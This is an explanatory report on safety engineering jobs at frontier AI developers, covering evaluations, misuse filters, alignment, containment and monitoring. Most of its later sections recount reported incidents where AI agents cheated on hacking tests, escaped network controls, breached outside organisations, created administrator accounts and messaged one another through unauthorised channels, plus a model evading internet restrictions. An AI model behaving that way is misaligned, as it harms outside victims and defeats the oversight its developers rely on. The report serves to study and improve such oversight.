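# Technical safety engineering roles at frontier AI developers

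## What technical safety engineering means at an AI developer

Technical safety engineering reduces the risk from an AI model by testing, changing, monitoring or containing the model and the systems around it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Their safety staff test whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and they build filters and monitors meant to block such misuse. They also correct unintended behavior in models and keep models confined during training.

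### From raw data to release

Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet, and can remove some dangerous knowledge as they do so. In pre-training, the first stage of training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the resulting "base model" usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface and a filter for harmful requests.

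Deployment can be external or internal. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to customers. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, often before release, and outsiders see little of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats internal deployment as a particular concern because a model used heavily inside an AI company might have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

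OpenAI divides work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on confinement and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's own trained behavior as access widens. A final inspection before launch would not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now says that frontier training should run without live internet access.

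### Misuse and misalignment

Anthropic's policy covers both misuse, in which a person causes harm with a model's help, and misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developer intended. One entry concerns models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns models with enough access and enough capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.

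Misuse and misalignment call for different engineering. In a misuse case the model may be doing exactly what the user asked, so an engineer can put a filter between the user and the model, restrict who gets access, or train the model to refuse. If the concern is misalignment, engineers have reason to doubt the model's good behaviour in a test. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will keep meeting its own criteria for misalignment, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for models that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

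Real incidents do not always fit into one category. Companies test for hacking ability largely because a criminal might exploit it, but in the Hugging Face breach the agents used that ability without a criminal directing them. Automated AI research is also hard to classify. Anthropic worries about it partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

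A safety framework is a company's published rules for which abilities it tests its models for and what it must do when a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. All twelve included protections for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. These counts are based on the policies as of late 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

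A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's framework requires extra protection. To set one, the company identifies a plausible route from the AI model to severe harm (a threat model), describes the ability that would make that route possible, and designs tests for that ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and for one that reaches Critical it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

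Tests alone rarely establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A model that fails a task today may succeed with better prompting or tools, so OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on ability. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold only because it could not show otherwise. It did this in August 2026 with a model named Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability.

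It is less clear how far these documents bind anyone. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The goals in its accompanying roadmaps are "not hard commitments". OpenAI's thresholds may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the Preparedness Framework. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI maintains its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this law and European rules, so its engineers work under two documents that can define catastrophic risk differently.

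### Neighbouring fields

Technical safety engineering protects people from harm that a model causes or helps others cause. Information security keeps a company's assets away from people who should not have them. At OpenAI those assets include customer data, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both fields are concerned with securing the weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared therefore cover weight security, though METR lists it separately from protections on deployed models.

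Content moderation applies a company's rules to what users post or request, and covers many harms that are far from catastrophic, such as harassment or fraud. In its job advertisement *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, OpenAI treats the related "trust and safety" work as another team's, though the same filter can serve both teams. Reliability engineering keeps a service running and fast. A chatbot can be reliable in this sense and still be unsafe, for example if it promptly answers a request for a nerve-agent recipe.

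Technical safety engineering at an AI developer most closely resembles safety engineering in older fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those fields analyse hazards by listing the ways a system can fail and tracing the consequences of each. Threat modelling serves a similar purpose for AI. They also build in redundancy, so that one broken part does not make the whole system fail. The AI counterpart is "defence in depth", the layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a strategy that developers are adopting.

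The comparison is weaker for failure rates, which are harder to estimate for AI models than for aircraft parts. If two filters each miss one attack in a hundred and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But someone looking for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) does not choose attacks at random, and a prompt that gets past the first filter may well get past the second, especially if both were trained on the same examples. Aircraft engineers can estimate a failure rate by testing many copies of one part under conditions close to those in actual use, whereas AI engineers face a new model each time, with abilities its predecessor lacked.

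OpenAI concedes much of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company treats such arguments as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of some harms, but its published tiers describe what a model can do and give no tolerable rate of failure. Its definition of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, sets a threshold for the size of an accident but not for its frequency.

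### Four functions under one title

A job with "safety" in its title can involve building protections, testing the model, deciding what may proceed, or checking that the other work was done. OpenAI's advertisement for a technical lead combines at least the first two. The lead builds protections by putting new methods into the training of the company's main models and launching safety improvements in its products. The lead also tests models by developing evaluations and looking for areas of risk. The listed duties include setting research strategy, but not deciding whether to hold back a model. At OpenAI, judgements on whether protections suffice may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a board committee.

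Checking, or assurance, requires people who did not do the work. An engineer who tests their own filter tends to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has brought in four outside organisations. One, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training, which is assurance in the strict sense. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That is closer to building and testing, even though Goodfire's staff work for a different company.

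### Three borderline jobs

A security engineer who isolates training machines to contain a model is doing technical safety engineering. OpenAI's measures include sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These are standard security tools, and OpenAI tests whether they contain the model by having its strongest models try to escape. When the same engineer encrypts weights to protect them from thieves, that work is information security, so the definition is better suited to classifying tasks than to classifying people.

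It is harder to say whether the definition covers a researcher who studies a model's internals with no product in mind. Interpretability, as this field is called, tries to work out what computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Anthropic plans to use it in assessments of its models' conduct, where evidence from inside the model could help if outward behaviour is misleading. A researcher whose methods feed such an assessment is helping to test the model and falls within the definition. One who studies, out of curiosity, how a model does arithmetic is doing science that may or may not become useful for safety. The work counts if there is a route from its findings to some test or change, whether or not the researcher has a product goal.

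The third case is a programme manager who runs the evaluation calendar and never writes a test. Timing matters because a result that arrives after release cannot trigger protection before it. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, posted on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It argued that the delay had allowed better tests, and extended the interval to six months. A manager who weighs such trade-offs and makes sure the tests cover the right version of the model is taking part in the testing, while one who only books the meetings is supporting it. Keeping the calendar does not in itself give either of them authority over the release.

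### The common job types

Four titles recur, though companies divide the work between them differently. A research scientist usually proposes new methods and designs experiments to test them. A research engineer makes those experiments run on large models, and often writes the training code or evaluation software. The two roles overlap, and Anthropic groups them together in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

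A software engineer builds the systems that have to work every day. For example, Anthropic's 2024 plans for filtering included software that scores a model's answer while the model is still producing it, so that the check adds little delay, and slower monitors that examine the text afterwards. A technical programme manager coordinates work across teams, tracks deadlines and dependencies, and needs enough technical knowledge to notice when a schedule will spoil a test. People with any of the four job titles may work on safety or on something else.

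### What the sources can show

A job advertisement shows the role a company intended when it wrote the text, but not whether anyone filled it or got the computing power and cooperation the duties assume. A framework shows what a company has committed to do while that version is in force. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

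There is less evidence of what developers do in practice. Anthropic's 2024 review is useful because it compares written rules with what staff did. Besides the missed deadline, the company admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, which raises the chance of underestimating the model. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal, but it was assessing its own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about internal deployment in particular.

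Press reports and court filings can reveal what companies would rather keep private, but a claim in a lawsuit is an allegation until a court has tested it. ITPro reported one such allegation in California's suit against OpenAI, in which the state's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Former employees have seen the practice from inside, but only from one team and only until they left, and people who leave and then speak publicly are unlikely to be typical of those who stayed.

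## The engineering work: testing, safeguards, alignment and containment

The work falls into four areas: capability evaluations and red-teaming, safeguards against misuse, alignment and interpretability, and the containment of research environments. Since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI has described at length how it organises this work. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta may organise it differently.

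### Capability evaluations and red-teaming

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, and how well. The engineer starts from a threat model, such as a criminal using the AI model to break into computer networks, and turns it into tasks that a program can score. OpenAI tests hacking with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve an answer called a flag, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

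The engineer then tries to draw out the model's full ability by giving it suitable tools and plenty of time, and by turning off the filters that customers would meet, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, some agents in these tests had reasoning budgets far larger than those in its products. Some of the tests in Anthropic's 2024 review fell short on this step. Doing it properly also carries a risk, because engineers are pushing the model hardest while it has the fewest safeguards.

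Scoring is difficult to get right. The published version of ExploitGym counts a success only if the model retrieved the flag through the intended flaw, whereas OpenAI's internal version did not check how the model got it. A model that cheated would therefore have scored as well as one that used the flaw, unless somebody read the transcripts. Most of the agents involved in the July incident had already worked out the flag by cheating.

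Impossible tasks distort the score in the other direction. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might have no solution. Suppose that all 198 are impossible and that a model solves 350 of the others. It scores 39% on the full set but 50% on the solvable tasks, so a reader who sees only the lower figure will underestimate the model. Impossible tasks also turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from the unsolved 198. Removing broken tasks is tedious, but for both reasons it is part of the evaluation engineer's job.

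After testing, the engineer hands over a report, which needs to give the model version, the test conditions, the results and a judgement on whether the model may have crossed a capability threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several departments, uses such findings when it recommends safeguards to senior management. Developers publish a version of the findings in the system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model. METR, which has compared the frameworks of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, notes that evaluations typically take place during training and both before and after deployment.

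Red-teamers look for failures by attacking the system in whatever way they think will work. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They tested successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI is now moving towards using its own models for red-teaming, at least for the security of its research systems. Red-teamers give the engineers who build safeguards a list of reproducible failures to work through. The list doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, because red-teamers look where they expect to find failures.

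OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* places the post on the Preparedness team. The researcher builds and refines evaluations with experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, designs red-teaming that examines the safety systems from end to end, and develops new protections. Combining testing and repair in one job is practical because someone who has just found a weakness knows best what a repair must do, but someone else then has to check that the protections work.

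### Safeguards against misuse

Engineers who build safeguards against misuse first need a definition of harmful use that is precise enough for two reviewers to label the same conversation the same way. Because a question about toxic doses may come from a nurse or a poisoner, the training examples have to include innocent conversations that look dangerous. The engineers use these examples to train a classifier, a program that scores each conversation. They then choose the score at which the system raises an alarm and decide what happens next. The system might block the answer, pass the conversation to a slower and more thorough check, or send it to a person who can suspend the account.

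OpenAI's customer products have filters that block some dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model. After the July incident, OpenAI found that these filters would have flagged the models' output in the ExploitGym tests, where engineers had deliberately left them off.

The engineers hand over a working filter, measurements of its errors, and a queue of flagged conversations with instructions for handling them. Operations staff, often in another department, work through the queue. OpenAI's careers page, for example, lists a Cyber Operations Lead for "Critical Harm Operations" under Trust & Safety and a Child Safety Enforcement Specialist under Intelligence & Investigations, while the Frontier Risk Mitigations researcher, who might build the protections, is under Safety Systems. If a filter raises too many false alarms, most of the extra work can therefore fall on people who did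 not build it.

A developer can suspend an account only if it runs the model itself. Meta has released the weights of some of its models, and anyone who downloads one can run it on their own computers. Engineers working on such a model have to rely more on what they can build into it before release.

### Illustration: a detector for rare misuse

In a hypothetical example, a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the nearly 10 million harmless ones. Despite these low error rates, less than 1% of the detector's alarms are correct, because it flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

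The developer therefore adds a second check that examines only the flagged conversations. It keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

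The detector misses 5 harmful conversations and the second check wrongly clears about 9 more, so about 14 go undetected. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the second check reduces daily review time from about 840 hours to under 16.

An engineer can change the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at either stage. Raising the threshold for an alarm lowers both, while better training examples or a larger classifier can improve one without worsening the other. The false-alarm rate matters far more to the reviewers than the catch rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 9%. The engineer has less influence over how many people use the service and how many of them mean harm, but the developer can change the mix by limiting its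 riskiest features to vetted customers.

The calculation assumes that every conversation is plainly harmful or harmless, that someone knows how many harmful ones there are, and that error rates stay constant. In practice, nobody can count the harmful conversations the detector missed. A random sample helps little, because 100,000 conversations would contain only about one harmful case. The second check's error rates must be measured on conversations the detector has already flagged, because the harmless ones among them look more suspicious than ordinary traffic. People who want to get past a filter keep trying, so the catch rate against them is probably lower than in testing. Their repeated attempts can also help reviewers, who may need only one alarm to examine the whole account.

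### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment engineers try to correct misbehavior that no harmful user directed. Their work often starts with an observed failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new evaluations based on those failures. It then worked on the model's alignment and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

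Before restoring limited access, engineers tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. This is a sensible way to test a repair, but it used a small set of known failures, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, which were the original problem.

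Engineers may have to search millions of training records to find the cause of a failure, as OpenAI did after the July incident. It found that the research model mainly responsible had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts during training, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded this. Engineers had meant to reward finished work, but a scoring program that checks only the result cannot distinguish an honest solution from a copied one.

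Engineers are addressing this by changing what the training rewards. OpenAI is making wider use of scoring programs that assess how a model completed its task and reward it for stopping or asking for clarification when the task is broken. It is also training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Customers want a model that finds clever shortcuts, so engineers must judge which shortcuts count as cheating, and OpenAI concedes that this distinction is difficult to make in training.

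Developers can also find failures in ordinary use. OpenAI has described a method in which a model reads conversations for signs, including unconscious ones, that the user was not well served. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But the method depends on the user reacting in some way, and a user who never discovers that an agent exceeded its permissions may have no reason to react.

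An alignment engineer gives post-training teams training examples, scoring programs and evaluations for their next run. The model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI offers this as reassurance about its products, but it also means that a model's good behaviour in a product is poor evidence of how it will behave in a research environment.

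Interpretability researchers may produce either a scientific finding or a working tool. OpenAI's monitoring of its research now begins with classifiers that read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word), according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

According to OpenAI's advertisement for a Technical Lead, Safety Research, the team wants new tests that can reveal a model's "inner goals" and new ways for people to oversee long tasks. The lead has to show that unproven approaches are feasible and will work at scale, and make sure that different teams' methods work together.

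### Containment and monitoring of research environments

A research environment is the set of machines and services on which a developer trains and tests its models. The engineer first works out what access each job needs, since a model cannot install software or read a web page from a completely sealed machine. They then grant only that access, put independent barriers around the job and set up alarms. They also need a written procedure for who responds to an alarm, who may stop the job and who approves a restart. Researchers use the finished environment, and security staff use the alarms and the procedure.

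OpenAI advertised a post in its Safety Systems department, *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), in March, four months before the incident, so it had evidently recognised the risk by then. Talanto's *Researcher (AI Safety)*, a job board's summary of an OpenAI post on the same risk, lists prevention, monitoring, detection, containment and enforcement among the duties.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

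In July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents powered by these models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The research model, which did most of the damage, was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

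OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

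The leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant. The security responders saw a broken service and repaired it, which was a reasonable response to an ordinary fault. They needed to know what another team had observed in May to see that the models were the continuing problem.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's staff didn't connect the attack with their tests until 20 July, after a further alarm. Stopping everything then took more than a week, and on 29 July they were still finding and shutting down a version of the research model.

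Commentators put much of the blame on OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory company IANS, drew attention to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response and, more firmly, in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

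Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report. They mainly studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own review. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw that review, as OpenAI (2026) announced at the time.

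Anthropic had an accident similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed later in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The promise suggests the rules were unclear in June, when the on-call staff let the run continue. Under the plan, security, safety and research staff will respond together. This should combine the relevant knowledge, although the teams can still disagree about who decides.

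The company also rebuilt the environments, using two separate layers of network isolation to cut high-risk workloads off from the live internet. Moving workloads there was slow and expensive, and it also delayed safety research because evaluations use the same kind of machines. OpenAI gave safety and alignment workloads priority in the move.

After the incident, OpenAI changed its monitoring more than its other safeguards. It had already monitored many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that went wrong. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. Like the two-stage misuse detector, the system runs a fast check on everything and uses slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators for suspicious cases. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes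 roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But during its investigation, the company used what it had learned about the incident to improve the system's detection of that kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is a weak test.

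OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the flagged process stops immediately at that point, but OpenAI describes the pause as something staff do.

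In September the procedure failed at this step. A research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome.

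### The 35-second stop

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each new job an identification number, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders the job to stop, Control Room denies permission and the model produces no more output for it. OpenAI put the check in this shared software because individual research programs change too often to hold a reliable off switch.

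OpenAI says that all further output ends within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop a model. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily to handle the volume of requests, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, all requests for model output also fail. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on frontier models in November and would extend to other research within days.

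CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start at the order to stop. The model may have been misbehaving for much longer. If the alert and the staff's decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before the order. Control Room would have helped in September once somebody had decided to stop the run, but much of the difficulty then was that nobody was sure whether to stop it.

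Automatic orders could save most of that hour, and The Insider reports that the monitoring model can now send one itself. But each false alarm then interrupts a legitimate experiment. If real violations are rare, even an accurate monitor may stop many more harmless jobs than dangerous ones. OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken, and CIOL notes that the company has disclosed no independent measurements of the system's performance.

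Control Room also cuts off only the model's output, so the research program that was using the model may keep running. It does not undo what an agent has already done. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. People would still have to do that work after a 35-second stop.

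## What a technical safety lead is responsible for

A technical safety lead directs safety engineering and is accountable for its results. The role is hard to judge from its title and is better defined by what the lead must deliver, what they control (people, computing power, access to models) and which decisions they can only advise on. A lead who must deliver a filter by launch day but has to borrow the engineers and computing power is in a weak position, however senior their title. Most public evidence about these roles comes from job advertisements and, for 2026, press reports of reorganisations at OpenAI.

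### The Head of Preparedness

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to run the programme behind its Preparedness Framework. It placed the job in its Safety Systems department and described the holder as the "directly responsible leader" for threat models, capability evaluations and safeguards (OpenAI, *Head of Preparedness*). Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, took the job in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

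Threat models come first because they determine what everyone else tests. If the hacking threat is a criminal with little skill, engineers measure how much the model helps a beginner, and filters on customer accounts are a sensible protection. If the threat is an agent that breaks out of a test on its own, engineers have to watch the model inside the research environment, and customer filters do not help. If the lead leaves out a route to harm, engineers will not test for it, and the test results will not show that it is missing.

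OpenAI wants capability evaluations that are precise and robust and that also keep up with rapid product cycles. These aims can conflict. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. If, for example, a thorough biology evaluation takes six weeks and a new model is ready every four, the lead has to choose a compromise and defend it. They can shorten the test, which gives engineers less time to draw out the model's full ability. They can also automate it, which loses some expert judgement, or reuse the previous model's results, which risks missing a new ability. The lead is also responsible for the quality of the scoring, including faults like those in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, where a model could score by cheating.

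OpenAI asks its Head of Preparedness to "oversee" the design of mitigations in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to make sure that the safeguards fit the threat models. Other people do much of the building. A filter for biology requests needs specialists to write examples, machines to train it on, product engineers to install it, and reviewers for the conversations it flags. According to the advertisement, the Head of Preparedness is responsible for the whole strategy but leads only a "small, high-impact team" for core research, and relies on cooperation with other teams for the rest. OpenAI does not state a headcount, budget or share of computing power in the advertisement, or promise access to models at any particular stage of training. Job advertisements seldom include such details, so the holder may have had these resources and this access anyway.

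OpenAI's Head of Preparedness advises on launches, guiding the interpretation of test results and ensuring that these "directly inform launch decisions", along with policy choices and safety cases. If a model turns out to have crossed the High threshold in biology two days before launch, they have to establish that, explain how sure the team is and say which safeguards are missing. OpenAI does not give them the power to postpone the launch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) made the post sound stronger, listing duties such as setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs further safeguards or limits on its deployment. OpenAI's own text only asks the holder to refine the framework as risks change. That gives them some influence over the thresholds, but OpenAI does not specify who approves the changes.

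The required experience suits someone who judges technical evidence and gets other teams to act on it. OpenAI asks for deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and for experience of rigorously testing complex systems. Candidates should be comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. Experience driving a project across several research teams can substitute for management experience. OpenAI lists experience in threat modelling as only "nice to have", although establishing threat models is one of the main duties. It also lists a background in biosecurity, cybersecurity or deceptive models as "nice to have". A technical safety lead could therefore start without expertise in any of the main risk domains and would depend on specialists to identify alarming results.

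OpenAI's Head of Preparedness supplies much of the evidence about a model's dangers, while colleagues describe that evidence to the public, arrange for outsiders to check it and act against customers who break the rules. David Robinson, the Safety Transparency Lead, wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Lama Ahmad, the frontier assurances lead, spoke for the company's programme of outside assessors in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The advertisement lists policy enforcement and governance staff among the people the Head of Preparedness works with.

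### Neighbouring posts

OpenAI's head of safety systems runs the department that contained the Head of Preparedness. Johannes Heidecke, who held the post from 2024 until July 2026, worked on preparedness evaluations, model alignment and reward systems based on written rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The job therefore covers both everyday misbehaviour and rare catastrophes, and its holder has to divide staff between them.

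A head of safety may also take part in dismissals. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, citing a "significant breach of trust". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said that he was called into a meeting with the company's head of safety and told that they no longer trusted him. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and he believes that OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns, which OpenAI denies. His account does not establish who made the decision.

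A head of alignment has to produce methods for making models behave as intended, including some that nobody has invented yet. The clearest public example of the resources such a lead can receive is OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in 2023 and led jointly by Jan Leike, then head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit that the team had four years to solve the problem of supervising AI systems much smarter than people, and would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. A lead with reserved computing power can run a large experiment without asking a product team to give up its machines. But the pledge covered a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into its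 four-year schedule.

Someone who leads a single research team, such as OpenAI's Technical Lead for Safety Research, has the narrower task of developing new methods and getting them into training. They can drop a method that fails and try another. The Head of Preparedness cannot drop biology just because the biology tests have proved difficult, and must judge each new model whether or not the science is ready.

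Anthropic's *Head of Responsible Scaling* role combines technical and governance work. The job listing is undated, but the duties presuppose the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which first appeared in September 2023. The holder's team handles capability evaluations, safety mitigations, policy drafting, and risk management and governance. The holder also builds relationships with independent testers, including those in government, represents the company to policymakers, and forecasts AI progress. The listed qualifications include experience in AI with a focus on safety, a record of leading projects across teams, and the ability to explain technical matters to laypeople. Anthropic does not require experience in designing evaluations, although the holder is to design the testing frameworks.

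Someone who both drafts the rules and runs the tests will quickly notice if a rule requires something nobody can test for. They will also know which rules the company is about to break, and may be tempted to relax them. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness faces a milder version of this temptation, because the job also includes revising the framework.

The Anthropic post's authority is less clear. Its holder advises, making "key recommendations to leadership", but also puts the policy's commitments into practice, "making critical decisions as needed". These decisions could range from setting the order of the tests to halting a training run. The holder works with the Trust & Safety team on developing safeguards and with the security team on protecting the models, but Anthropic mentions no authority over either team. As at OpenAI, people outside the lead's own team do much of the necessary work.

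### Who held the posts in 2026

WIRED reported in July that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and head of alignment, would become vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would report to her as interim head of safety systems. A newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, has Glaese reporting to Chen. This is limited evidence, though it fits with Chen having announced the change. In August a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

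| Company | Post | Holder | Manager | Source and date |
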